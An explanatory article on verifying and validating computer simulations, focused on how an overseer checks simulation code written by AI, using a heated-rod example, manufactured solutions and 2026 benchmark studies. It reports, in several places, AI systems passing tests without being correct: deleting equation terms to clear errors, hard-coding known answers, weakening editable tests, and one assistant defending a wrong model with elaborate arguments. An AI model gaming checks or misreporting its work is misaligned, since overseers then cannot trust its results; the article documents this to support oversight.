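# Verification and validation of simulation models, applied to simulations written by AI

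## What verification and validation mean for a simulation

Engineers and scientists use verification and validation to work out how far to trust a computer simulation. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation tests whether those equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use. Computational scientists distinguish the two terms, which are synonyms in everyday English, because a simulation can pass one test and fail the other. The code needs fixing if verification fails, and the model needs improving if validation fails.

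Verification and validation matter most when nobody can run the real event. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) gives the examples of a full-scale nuclear containment building failing and a fire spreading through a high-rise office block. Often the person who vouched for such a simulation had also written the program. Now that AI systems write simulations too, an overseer who did not write the program has to decide whether to accept it.

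### From a rod to a number

An aluminium rod half a metre long is insulated along its sides, and ice water keeps both ends at 0 °C. At the start, the temperature along the rod follows half a sine wave, peaking at 100 °C in the middle. How warm is the middle after 250 seconds?

Answering starts with a choice of mathematical model. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones, and physicists describe that flow along a rod with the heat equation:

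∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

Here T is the temperature at distance x along the rod and time t. The thermal diffusivity α is a property of the metal that sets how fast temperature differences even out, roughly 0.0001 square metres per second for aluminium. According to the equation, a point cools when it is hotter than the average of its neighbours and warms when it is colder. This is a differential equation, which relates rates of change, so someone still has to solve it for the temperature. The equation alone has infinitely many solutions. To pick out one, the modeller adds an initial condition (the temperature everywhere at the start) and boundary conditions (what happens at the ends, here held at 0 °C). The equation, conditions and material data together make up the mathematical model, which older texts call the conceptual model.

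A computer cannot store the temperature at infinitely many points, so the programmer discretises: divides the rod into segments, keeps the temperature only at the points where they meet (the mesh), and moves forward in small jumps of time. The aerospace engineer Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, uses the simplest scheme of this kind as a worked case. It turns the equation into one line of arithmetic:

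new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + (α Δt / Δx²) × (Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁)

Tᵢ is the temperature at mesh point i, Δx the distance between points and Δt the time step. Roy expands each term as a series and shows that this arithmetic solves the heat equation plus some leftover terms, the largest of them proportional to Δt and to Δx². The leftover terms shrink as the mesh spacing and the time step shrink, but at any size a computer can run they leave a gap between the exact solution and the computed one, called the discretisation error. The programmer then codes the arithmetic, and the computer repeats it until 250 simulated seconds have passed and outputs a number.

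This rod is simple enough to solve by hand as well. The middle should be at 100 × exp(−π²αt/L²), with L the rod's length, which is 37.3 °C. With the exact answer known, each kind of mistake has a visible price:

| Calculation | Middle of the rod after 250 s |
|---|---|
| Exact solution of the model | 37.3 °C |
| Correct program, 4 segments, 4 time steps | 34.4 °C |
| Correct program, 16 segments, 64 time steps | 37.1 °C |
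| Program with a spacing bug, 16 segments, 64 time steps | 32.6 °C |
| Exact solution, with α uncertain by 5% either way | 35.5 to 39.2 °C |
| Exact solution of a better model, if the sides are in fact bare | about 25 °C |

The program has a common bug that makes it divide the rod's length by the number of mesh points, seventeen, instead of the number of segments, sixteen. The run is a silent failure because it ends normally, with a smooth curve and the correct 0 °C at both ends, but the answer is almost five degrees out. The bare rod in the last row (one centimetre thick, in still air at 0 °C) is the worst case. A finer mesh doesn't fix it, because the original equation has no term for heat leaving through the sides.

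Oberkampf, Blottner and Aeschliman (1995), in *Methodology for Computational Fluid Dynamics Code Verification/Validation*, sort the errors of any such simulation, including heat conduction, into physical modelling, discretisation, programming and computer round-off, the last of which is negligible for the rod. They also give a much less artificial example of a wrong model, in which two researchers computed the flow past a long cylinder in both two and three dimensions. The two-dimensional run gave a drag coefficient of 1.44 and the three-dimensional run gave 1.24, which is very near the experimental value. Both runs settled into a regular, reasonable-looking pattern, and nothing in the two-dimensional output showed that the model was wrong.

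Uncertain inputs also belong on the list. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a course from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives them as one reason all models are wrong, since every model needs data about the system, and those data are approximate or sometimes impossible to measure.

### Four activities and their order

Code verification means showing that a program solves its stated equations correctly, by testing it on problems with known answers. ASME describes it as a software testing procedure in which the tester runs the program on a series of finer meshes and compares each result with a reference solution. This comparison catches errors such as the division by seventeen.

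Solution verification means estimating the numerical error of a particular run whose exact answer is unknown, and it is the check that would catch the four-segment mesh. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, explains that one *evaluates* the error when the answer is known and can only *estimate* it otherwise. For smooth problems, according to Roy, a team generally verifies a code once for a given set of options, but has to verify the solution again for every run that differs significantly from earlier ones. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, complains of buyers of commercial packages who expect a "really good code" to spare them this tedious work.

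Validation means measuring how well the model's predictions agree with experiment, for a stated use. For the rod, that means comparing the predicted temperatures with thermometer readings. The stated use matters because an error of five degrees may be harmless to someone deciding whether the rod is safe to touch but too large for someone calibrating a sensor with it. For this reason, Roache insists that people can validate only a calculation or a range of calculations, not a code. Some philosophers of science doubt that anyone can validate a model of a natural system at all. Uncertainty quantification means working out how uncertain a prediction is, given the uncertainty in the inputs, the numerics and the model itself.

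Roache wants people to do verification before validation, and the rod shows why. If the insulation is poor and lets through a third of the heat that bare sides would lose, the middle of the real rod is at about 32.5 °C. A correct program for a perfectly insulated rod gives 37.1 °C, which disagrees with the thermometer, while the program with the bug gives 32.6 °C, which closely matches it. If the rod is twice as thick, its middle stays warmer, at about 34.8 °C, but the buggy program still gives 32.6 °C, and the engineer who trusted the first comparison doesn't know what went wrong. Oberkampf and Trucano point out that several errors can cancel and make a solution appear validated, which is why they treat verification as the first step of validation.

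Code verification comes before solution verification for a similar reason. If a programmer has typed in the wrong value for α, refining the mesh makes the result converge to the wrong temperature. Uncertainty quantification comes last because it needs the error estimates from all the earlier steps. If the program is faulty, running it a thousand times with varied inputs only measures the spread of its wrong answers.

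Specialists disagree about whether verification ever finishes. Roache holds that a team can and should complete it without any physical experiment, though he grants that a clear mismatch with a trusted measurement would give reason to suspect the code. Oberkampf and Trucano see verification as an ongoing process, since nobody can prove a complex code free of errors. In their view, the budget or the intended use determines when it stops, and the work should be repeated whenever someone modifies the code.

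### Where the terms come from

The slogans for verification and validation began in software engineering. In 1984 Barry Boehm proposed two questions for developers, according to GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Roache's version for simulations is "solving the equations right" for verification and "solving the right equations" for validation. He credits it to Boehm and to Frederick Blottner, a Sandia aerodynamicist. In *Accurate Navier-Stokes results for the hypersonic flow over a spherical Nosetip*, Blottner had computed very fast flow over a sphere and estimated his errors from three grids.

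According to Oberkampf and Trucano, operations researchers, who modelled things like factories and military conflicts, were the first to argue about the terms, and the Society for Computer Simulation published the first formal definitions. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) later defined verification as checking whether the products of one phase of software development meet the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation as checking whether the finished program complies with its requirements. Neither definition mentions accuracy. Software engineers still use the words in this sense, so a programmer who reports that a solver is "verified" may mean only that it meets its specification.

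The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998) takes its definition of validation word for word from the US Defense Department's modelling office. Under that definition, validation determines how faithfully a model represents the real world for its intended uses. The *Guide* changes the Department's definition of verification, which left unclear whether the accuracy of the numerical solution counted. In the *Guide*, verification determines whether the program accurately represents both the developer's conceptual description of the model and the solution to the model.

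ASME followed in 2006 with a guide for solid mechanics. According to SimTK's *Glossary and Definitions/verification*, the guide defines verification as a comparison of the program with "the underlying mathematical model" and doesn't mention the developer. The guide has since grown into a family of standards. ASME (2026) lists separate ones for solid mechanics, for fluids and heat transfer, and for medical devices, plus a common terminology from 2022.

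### Two ways an AI writes a simulation

*Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) reviews several dozen systems that use language models for this kind of work. Most of those that produce ordinary numerical simulations do one of two things.

Some systems write a new solver from scratch. CodePDE generates solver programs in Python, repairs the ones that crash or return invalid numbers, refines the promising ones based on their measured performance, and keeps the best. AutoPDE keeps its choices of formulation, discretisation and resolution explicit so that it can revise them after a pilot run. For the rod, a system like these would write the line of arithmetic above and the loop around it.

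Other AI systems write the input for an established package. MetaOpenFOAM and Foam-Agent take a request in ordinary language and prepare a case for OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid-flow package, drawing on its tutorials and using its error messages to correct their files. AutoFEA does similar work for CalculiX, a package for stresses in structures. In these systems, the package does the arithmetic, and the AI supplies the geometry, mesh, material data and boundary conditions and chooses among the package's options. The two approaches overlap. One system in the review modifies and recompiles OpenFOAM's own code for a particular case, and another adds new modules to an existing library.

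The errors an overseer has to look for depend on whether the AI wrote the solver or only used it. Roache lists five places where errors can arise in testing a code: writing the code, writing its instructions, setting up the problem, coding the benchmark, and interpreting the results. He assigns the first two to the code's author and the other three to its user. An AI that prepares an OpenFOAM case is only a user, and OpenFOAM's developers are responsible for the solver. An AI that writes its own solver, tests it and reports the result is both author and user. Roache, following Blottner, thought that building a code, running it and developing its physical models was too much for one person.

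### What the classical practice takes for granted

Machine-generated code is older than language models. In the 1980s Roache and Stanly Steinberg used a computer algebra system to generate about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran, far too much to check by reading, and verified it by testing. Roache described this as code from "artificial intelligence methods". But he and Steinberg had chosen the equations themselves, and the algebra system had no incentive to pass the tests. Classical practice relies on conditions like these, mostly without stating them, and each is weaker when a modern AI system writes the code.

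One assumption behind verification is that the author knows which equations the program is meant to solve. In Roache's account, verification starts when the code author defines these equations precisely. An AI starts from somebody else's request and fills in whatever the request leaves out. For example, "a rod with its ends in ice water" leaves open whether the sides lose heat. If the AI assumes that they do not, code verification will confirm only that the program solves the insulated case. AI-written inputs that run without errors often encode the wrong equations. The nearest classical term for the missing check is "input verification", which the National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* defines as determining that the data entered represent what the developer intends. Both this definition and the AIAA's, which makes the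 developer's description the standard, fit AI-written simulations poorly because the overseer needs to know whether the program matches what the overseer intended.

Roache says that a large user community also builds confidence in a code, though it is not part of verification. In his experience, the vexing bugs come from unusual combinations of options and from code that switches method under certain conditions, and years of varied use are a good way to find them. A solver that an AI has just written has had only one user. If an AI instead prepares input for an established package, the package still has its record of use, but the input file is new and may combine settings that few people have used together.

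Roache thinks it is ridiculous to expect code builders not to verify their own code, and says he would trust their results if they presented them in full, because "fraud is not usually the issue". An AI author's results can be untrustworthy without fraud. A system that writes many candidate programs and keeps the one with the best score tends to select for high scores, which incorrect programs can also achieve. Likewise, a model rewarded for passing tests during training tends to write programs that pass, whether or not they are correct. When the author can see a test and gains by passing it, a pass is weaker evidence of correctness than when a human wrote the code to get the physics right and ran the test afterwards.

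An overseer who cannot rely on these conditions can still redo the work. Roache calls it confirmation when someone other than the code builder runs the calculations independently. Every other check can be judged by whether it takes less work and is more reliable than redoing the calculation. For the rod, redoing it is easily the better choice, because the whole program is about twenty lines. For a solver of several thousand lines, a test on a problem with a known answer may settle in an afternoon what a rewrite would take weeks to settle, provided that the overseer, and not the AI, chose the problem.

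## Checking that the program encodes the intended equations

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that had to simulate heat flowing through a steel rod over time and left out ∂T/∂t, the rate at which the temperature changes. The program ran without an error and finished in a single time step, because it had computed the temperatures the rod would eventually settle into. For the aluminium rod with both ends in ice water, the same omission would give 0 °C everywhere, which somebody would probably notice. For a rod with one hot end and one cold end, it would give a temperature that changes in a straight line from one end to the other, which looks plausible.

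Code verification would not catch this, because the program accurately solves the steady equation it encodes. The overseer of an AI-written program therefore needs an intent check first, which compares the equations in the program with the ones they asked for.

Checking the physics of the output doesn't replace checking that the program encodes the intended equations. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, had language models prepare inputs for GEOS, a simulator of underground flow, to model storing carbon dioxide in rock. One request was to inject 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor until day 3,650. The AI's inputs set the rate to 10 or 5 kilograms per second and never stopped the injection. The stored mass still grew by exactly the amount injected, so the mass-balance check passed. Comparing the injection rate and schedule in the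 inputs with the request exposes the errors.

### From the input file back to the equations

Song and colleagues built their checker for MOOSE, an open-source package in which the user describes a simulation by listing objects in an input file. The most important objects are kernels, each of which adds one term to the equations.

MOOSE uses the finite element method, which works with a rearranged version of the heat equation. It multiplies the equation by a test function ψ, integrates along the rod, and finds the temperature that makes the result zero for every test function in a chosen set. With the end temperatures fixed, the equation becomes:

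∫ ψ (∂T/∂t) dx + ∫ α (∂ψ/∂x)(∂T/∂x) dx = 0

One kernel supplies the first integral, another supplies the second, and other objects set the temperatures at the ends and the starting temperature. Since each object makes a fixed contribution, a simple program can reconstruct the equations from the list of objects without running the simulation or using a language model.

The checker looks up each kernel in a table and records the variable it acts on, the type of operator (such as diffusion or time derivative) and its coefficient. It also records the type, place and value of each boundary and initial condition, and whether the run steps through time or solves for a steady state. If a kernel is missing from the table, the checker lists it separately and leaves it out of the score. The table covers 762 of the 766 kernel entries in the benchmark's reference files, but it would not include a kernel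 that an AI has written from scratch.

A "physics contract" is a structured list of the program's terms, boundary conditions, initial conditions, coefficients, time scheme and domain. A second contract lists what the request calls for. The checker matches variables by the operators that act on them, so the AI can call the temperature either T or u. It then compares the two contracts item by item.

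### Scoring a program with a missing term

The Intent Fidelity Score (IFS) is the weighted share of items that match:

IFS = 1 − (total weight of the failed items) / (total weight of all items)

The weights are 4 for a missing time derivative, 3 for a wrong main operator, 2 for a missing coupling between variables or the wrong type of boundary or initial condition, 1 for a wrong value, and 0.7 for a missing source. Song and colleagues call these weights engineering choices.

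Suppose an electric current also heats the aluminium rod, fast enough to warm it by 0.1 °C per second if no heat escaped. Program A leaves out the time derivative and program B leaves out the heating. Ignoring the items for coefficient values and the time scheme, to keep the sum short, the scores are:

| Item in the contract | Weight | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time derivative | 4 | missing | match |
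| Diffusion | 3 | match | match |
| Left end at 0 °C | 2 | match | match |
| Right end at 0 °C | 2 | match | match |
| Starting temperature | 2 | match | match |
| Heat source | 0.7 | match | missing |
| **Score** | 13.7 in all | 1 − 4/13.7 = 0.71 | 1 − 0.7/13.7 = 0.95 |

Song and colleagues send a program back for repair when it scores below 0.85. Program A goes back and program B passes, although B puts the middle of the rod at 37.3 °C after 250 seconds and the right answer is 56.5 °C. The comparison found that B was missing the source, but the weighting still gave B a passing score. An overseer should therefore read the list of failed items and not rely on the total.

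### Results on 220 requests

Song and colleagues built MooseBench to measure how often AI-written inputs go wrong in this way. It contains 220 simulation requests in seven families of physics. Almost half are heat conduction problems, steady or changing in time. The rest cover elasticity, plasticity, two kinds of coupled flow through porous rock, and phase-field models, which track moving boundaries such as those between crystal grains. The requests state every boundary condition and material value in ordinary engineering language, with no MOOSE terms. An expert wrote a reference input for each request, and the checker turned it into the reference contract.

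In the full method, a language model first extracts a contract from the request and then writes the input file from it. The checker compares the file with the contract and lists any mismatches, and the model gets up to two rounds of repair. In one case, a substance v decays and produces a second substance u. The input written directly from the request had the wrong boundary condition on u and no term linking u to v, so the two substances evolved independently. It ran without an error and scored 0.62. One round of repair raised the score to 0.98.

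The main experiment compared this method with repair guided only by MOOSE's error messages. Both versions had the same fixed software for filling mechanical gaps, such as missing default settings. The scores here come from the expert's contract, which the models never saw. All percentages are shares of the 220 cases:

| Model | Repair guided by | Ran | Ran, scored 0.85 or more | Ran, scored below 0.85 |
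|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | error messages | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | error messages | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | error messages | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

An overseer sees only the programs that run. After repair from error messages, about half of the programs that ran scored below 0.85. With feedback on the equations, about a third still did. The definition of "ran" is loose, since it includes any input that MOOSE started to solve before the first error, or that showed no error within two seconds.

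Repair from error messages works poorly, partly because deleting something is an easy way to get rid of an error. In one elasticity case, the input referred to a material property it had not defined. The model removed the stress terms, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. Taverniers and colleagues saw the same thing in GEOS, where an AI regenerated an input to clear some warnings and dropped the event that drove the solver. The simulation then exited without taking any time steps.

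The comparison in the table changes two things, because the equation-guided version also makes the model write a contract before it writes any code. Another experiment, run without the gap-filling software, measured their effects separately. Sonnet's average score was 0.744 when it wrote the input directly, 0.800 when it wrote a contract first, and 0.816 when it also received the list of mismatches. Most of Sonnet's gain therefore came from writing the contract, while most of the gain for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek came from receiving the mismatches.

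In the main experiment, however, the part of the score that covers coefficients fell for all three models (from 0.745 to 0.633 for Sonnet), while the part that covers terms rose. For one weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the share of programs that ran but scored low rose slightly, from 28.2% to 29.1%, because many more of its programs ran. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

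### What gets past the check

The benchmark has an expert's contract to compare with, but an overseer with a new request does not. A language model has to extract the contract, and if it misreads the request, the program can match the contract and still be wrong. If the model mistakenly treats the rod's sides as insulated, both the contract and the program will lack a term for heat loss, and the score will be 1. Having a different model extract the contract made little difference on average. DeepSeek scored 0.765 working from its own contracts and 0.772 working from GPT-5.4's. It is better for the overseer to read the contract, which for the rod is about half a dozen lines and takes no knowledge of MOOSE to read.

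Wrong numbers are harder for the checker to catch than missing terms. MOOSE often keeps values such as conductivity in separate material definitions, sometimes several steps removed from the kernel that uses them, and the checker does not follow the whole chain. Song and colleagues ran 30 pairs of simulations, each with one correct version and one containing a deliberate error, and every run converged. Errors in the structure of the equations lowered the score, but some coefficient errors left it close to 1 even though the computed fields were clearly different. Of 766 imperfect inputs that models wrote directly from requests, 12.5% had only coefficient or material errors, and their average score was 0.94.

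A second score, for material values, fills part of this gap. Among 176 inputs whose material values could be compared with the reference, it flagged 32 that had scored well on structure. Taverniers and colleagues' check in GEOS also compares values, region by region. They planted seven defects in an input and switched off the checks that normally run before the simulation. Two of the seven runs finished and passed every physics check. In one, the rock layer that should seal the carbon dioxide in had the permeability of the storage rock below it. That permeability is normal for rock, so only a comparison with the request could show that it was assigned to the wrong layer.

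The checker can also miss a term that has the right type but the wrong form. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, followed a researcher new to MOOSE who used GPT and Claude to model graphene growing from methane in a furnace. The gas warms by 970 °C on its way in, so its density falls about fourfold. The term for methane carried by the flow must therefore be ∇·(ρuY), where ρ is the density, u the velocity and Y the methane fraction. Without literature to guide them, both assistants started with ∇·(uY), which is right only for constant density. The run converged and showed methane depleted around the copper foil where the graphene grows, as the real reaction would cause.

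Song and colleagues' table compares terms by labels such as "advection", meaning transport by a flow. It gives that label to both v·∇u and ∇·(vu), which differ wherever the flow expands, so a program could swap one for the other and still match. The label "other" includes both the term for flow through porous rock and a kernel that contributes nothing. A run with the reaction switched off, in which the methane should have stayed uniform, exposed the methane error.

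Even a perfect comparison of equations would leave mesh quality, solver convergence and discretisation error unchecked. Those remain the job of verification.

### Other simulation languages

MOOSE is a convenient case because its input files are lists of equation terms. Song and colleagues tried the same approach on four other simulation languages, using only DeepSeek and without running any of the programs. On sets of only 7 to 11 cases each, drawn mostly from the languages' documentation, feedback on the equations raised the average score from 0.862 to 0.926 in FreeFEM, from 0.769 to 0.943 in FiPy and from 0.793 to 0.831 in Devito. In UFL, the language of the FEniCS package, the average rose from 0.580 to 0.749 on 30 hard cases and stayed at 0.779 on 25 more typical ones. The trials suggest that the method can transfer to languages in which the user writes equations more or less directly.

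OpenFOAM, the fluid-flow package that several AI systems write input for, does not expose its equations in this form, and Song and colleagues say it would need a different kind of contract. A solver in plain Python is even harder to check. The rod program is one line of arithmetic inside a loop, with nothing labelled "diffusion", so a checker would have to work backwards from the arithmetic to recover the heat equation, as Roy did by hand.

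### Asking a language model to read the code

An overseer with free-form code could ask another language model what the code simulates. Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, tested this with Solver2System, a dataset of 32 short Python solvers for heat, waves and two kinds of fluid equation. Each solver comes with its governing equation, a plain-language description and a table of its output. The researchers corrupted one of the four items, or none, and asked eight open-weight models whether all four described the same system.

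The models reported a disagreement in 47% of the cases where there was none. They noticed corrupted code least often, 63% of the time. At these rates, if half the programs an overseer checked were corrupted, only about 57% of the alarms would be real. When the code was at fault, the models blamed the output in 21% of cases. Newer Qwen models were better at identifying which item was wrong, but they raised false alarms about as often as older ones.

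Stronger models did much better on a related task. Berman and colleagues asked two Gemini models to judge whether a solver was physically valid, first from reading the code and then after up to six actions in which they could run it, change it or analyse its output. Running the code added 9.3 percentage points to the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. Gemini 3.7 Flash, on its high reasoning setting, was 93% accurate from reading alone and gained 1.9 points. By the end it had rejected 124 of the 128 faulty programs.

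Models sometimes rightly rejected a program without identifying what was wrong with it. When Gemini 2.5 with reasoning rightly rejected a program, its explanation missed every actual defect 31% of the time, according to a stronger model that graded the explanations. Gemini 3.7 always named at least one actual defect in such cases. In one failure, however, it passed a wave solver with a spurious forcing term because it had compared the output with values expected from the faulty simulator itself.

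Asking the AI that wrote the program to check it is riskier. In the graphene project, Claude's reaction model at first lacked the factor that stops growth once graphene covers the surface. A later revision had an upside-down density formula, so the simulated surface filled about 200 times too fast. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it with increasingly detailed arguments about reaction rates. Chiang and He found the errors by comparing the model with published equations term by term, an intent check done by hand.

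Gemini 3.7's high scores also come from a different task than the one in MooseBench. Berman and colleagues gave the Gemini models no request to compare the code with, so the models had to infer the intended system from the code. The planted defects, such as flipped signs, produced symptoms like runaway growth or spurious oscillations, but a missing term often produces no such symptoms. A model that sees only program B, which omits the rod's electric current, would be right to call it a valid simulation of a cooling rod.

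## Testing the code on problems with known answers

An overseer who cannot tell from a program's code which equations it solves can still test it on a problem whose answer they know. The exact solution for the aluminium rod gave 37.3 °C in the middle, so a program that converges to any other value as the mesh gets finer has a bug.

Exact solutions are scarce, and the equations that have them tend to be too simple to test much of a simulation's code. Roache says some early accuracy claims for commercial fluid-flow packages were misleading because they relied on textbook cases such as steady flow along a straight pipe. In that flow, the term for advection (here, the fluid carrying its own momentum) is zero everywhere, so a package with a badly wrong advection term would still get the right answer.

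### Choosing the answer first

A manufactured solution avoids the shortage. The tester picks a formula as the answer and then works out which problem it answers.

Take a rod of length 1 with heat generated inside it, after its temperature u has stopped changing. In suitable units, the equation is −u″ = f, where u″ is the second derivative of the temperature and f is the heating at each point. The test has four steps:

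1. Choose the answer, say u = sin(πx).
2. Differentiate it twice. This gives u″ = −π² sin(πx), so the heating must be f = π² sin(πx), which is the source term. The formula is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so both ends are at 0.
3. Give the program f and the end temperatures, and run it on several meshes.
4. Compare each result with sin(πx), and measure how fast the error shrinks.

Suppose the program uses central differences, the same approximation as the rod program, with spacing h between mesh points:

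(−uᵢ₋₁ + 2uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁) / h² = f(xᵢ)

In theory its error is close to C × hᵖ once h is small, where C is a constant and p, the order of accuracy, is 2. Halving the spacing should therefore cut the error to a quarter. Dividing the errors e₁ and e₂ from two meshes cancels C and gives the observed order:

p = log(e₁/e₂) / log(r)

Here r is the factor by which the spacing shrank. The table shows the error at the midpoint, where the exact answer is 1, for a correct program and two faulty ones. One faulty program has a coefficient that is 1% too large, so it solves −1.01u″ = f. The other has the same bug as the rod program, which calculates the spacing from the number of mesh points instead of the number of segments.

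| Spacing | Correct program | Coefficient 1% too large | Spacing bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00827 | 0.0017 | 0.167 |
| 0.05 | 0.00206 | 0.0079 | 0.091 |
| 0.025 | 0.000514 | 0.0094 | 0.048 |
| Observed order, last two meshes | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

On the coarsest mesh, the program with the wrong coefficient looks almost five times as accurate as the correct one. The wrong coefficient makes the answer about 1% too low, the coarse mesh makes it about 0.8% too high, and the two errors nearly cancel. Anyone who compared the programs only on that mesh would keep the wrong one, and so would an AI system that generates many candidates and keeps the one with the best score. Refining the mesh shrinks the mesh error but not the error from the coefficient, so the total error grows towards 0.0099.

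The error from the spacing bug does go to zero, because a difference of one, as between 40 and 41, matters less as the numbers grow. But the error only halves each time, when it should fall to a quarter. A tester who checked only that the error was shrinking would accept this program.

Some tests don't need mesh refinement. If u = x(1 − x), then f = 2, and central differences give the exact answer of 0.25 at the midpoint on any mesh. The program with the wrong coefficient gives 0.2475 on every mesh, so one run on a coarse mesh finds the bug. Such a test is a good first check, but it cannot measure the order of accuracy because a correct program has no error to shrink. Pautz (2001), in *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, started this way with Attila, a Los Alamos program that computes how radiation travels through matter, and traced its wrong answers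 to mistakes in the input routines.

### Harder equations

The same recipe works on equations that nobody could solve by hand. Roache's example is Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow that adds an advection term to the heat equation:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = α ∂²u/∂x²

He chooses u = A + sin(x − Ct), a wave moving at speed C. Putting this formula into each term of the equation leaves a remainder, and that remainder is the source term to add on the right:

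Q = −C cos(x − Ct) + [A + sin(x − Ct)] cos(x − Ct) + α sin(x − Ct)

With Q added, the wave is the exact answer. Its formula also gives the starting values and whichever type of boundary condition the tester wants to check, such as a fixed value, a fixed slope or a mixture of both. Roache reuses the wave for an equation with an added turbulence term, and only Q changes. For long equations, a computer algebra program does the differentiation and writes the source term as code.

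The chosen answer doesn't have to be physically realistic, because the arithmetic is the same either way. Roache warns that realistic answers can be worse, since they often make some terms so small that a mistake in them barely shows. He recommends an answer that keeps all the terms within about a factor of ten of each other in size.

An observed order below the predicted one can mean that the prediction is wrong, not the code. Attila's developers had expected all its results to be third-order accurate, but Pautz measured third order only for averages over the whole problem and second order for the detailed fields. The code was correct, but the earlier analysis behind the prediction had covered only one spatial dimension.

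An error in the test can also produce the wrong order. Pautz at first gave Attila the source's values at single points when its method needed weighted averages, and that alone changed the measured order. Roache adds that a program that solves its equations by repeated approximation will also show the wrong order if it stops too early. The overseer of an AI-written program should expect some false alarms of this kind, which take time to investigate but don't lead anyone to accept a wrong program.

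### A blind test with planted mistakes

*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000) describes a test of the method at Sandia National Laboratories. Salari had written and verified a full fluid-flow code for both compressible and incompressible flow. Knupp then planted mistakes in it, and Salari used manufactured solutions to look for them without knowing what Knupp had done. According to Roache's account, one of the 21 cases was a placebo with no mistake, and several involved something other than the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the results.

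Ten of the planted mistakes would have made the solution less accurate, and Salari found all ten. He also found several less serious ones, and missed several that had no effect on the order of accuracy. The study covers one code, which Salari knew well, and only the mistakes that one colleague thought of. But Salari didn't need to know the code to see that an order of accuracy was wrong. Roache (2002), in a paper also titled *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, writes that the method has a "theorem-like quality" when combined with mesh refinement.

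Several kinds of mistake remain invisible to it:

- **Mistakes that do not change the answer.** A bug that makes an equation solver take ten times as many steps wastes computing time but leaves the result the same.
- **Mistakes in a term that the chosen answer doesn't use.** If the answer is a function of x plus a function of y, the mixed derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y is zero, and any error in that term vanishes with it.
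- **Mistakes in code that the test never runs.** Roache thinks it would take "some strange coding" to nullify a mesh refinement test, and suggests one possibility, a limit on a parameter that the test never reaches.
- **Approximations that do not improve with the mesh.** A simulation of flow past a wing has to cut off the surrounding air somewhere. The error from cutting it off too close stays the same on any mesh, and a manufactured solution supplies exact values at the cut, so the test does not show it.

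The second kind is easy to reproduce. Suppose the program for −u″ = f ignores the end temperatures it receives and always uses zero. If the known answer is u = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends, the program passes with an observed order of 2. If the known answer is u = sin(πx) + 1 + x, the end temperatures should be 1 and 2, but the source term is the same, so the program still returns about 1 at the midpoint instead of 2.5.

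### Why the method suits code written by an AI

This classical practice carries over especially well to AI-written code because the overseer only has to differentiate a formula, which is much easier than solving the equation, as the author must. Differentiation is mechanical and takes a few lines in a computer algebra system. The overseer also doesn't have to understand the code, and can make a new test at any time by changing the formula.

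The test also partly serves as an intent check, provided that the overseer derives the source term from the equation they asked for. Suppose the rod loses heat through its sides, so that the intended equation is −u″ + u = f, but the AI leaves out the loss and solves −u″ = f. With u = sin(πx), the intended equation gives f = (π² + 1) sin(πx). As the mesh is refined, the AI's program then converges to 1.101 at the midpoint instead of 1. If the AI derives the source term from its own equation, it gets f = π² sin(πx), and the program passes with an order of 2.

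Wrong numbers show up in the same way, including the material values that Song and colleagues' checker had trouble tracing. A 1% error in a conductivity looks just like the 1% error in the table. To catch these errors, the overseer has to run the test with the same material values as the real simulation. The test replaces the real starting temperatures and boundary values with its own, so the overseer still has to check those directly against the request.

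Roache reports an objection from a reviewer, Rider, that the source terms used in manufactured solutions are difficult, prone to error and need extensive debugging. Roache accepts that the method takes effort to learn, but thinks it saves work overall, because one good manufactured solution can replace a set of simple ones. If a code has 100 combinations of options that need separate tests, and each would otherwise need ten classical problems, the method cuts the number of mesh refinement studies from 1,000 to 100.

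That burden is much lighter for a program that an AI wrote for one job, since it may have only one combination of options. Symington, the technical officer of the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, writes that vendors do most of the verification of commercial codes but cannot rigorously test every combination of features. When he worked for a major vendor with a strict quality system, the company still filed a significant number of bug reports every week. But a solver written by an AI has no vendor, so the overseer has to test it or arrange for someone else to.

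### What the overseer has to arrange

An AI that knows the solution to a test problem can write a program that simply returns it. Withholding the solution is not quite enough, because anyone who knows calculus can work out that f = π² sin(πx) with both ends at zero gives u = sin(πx). It is safer to choose the solution after the AI has submitted its program, so that the program cannot contain it. If the program fails and the AI revises it, the overseer should test the new version with a different solution. The overseer should also run the comparison themselves, since agents sometimes weaken tests that they can edit.

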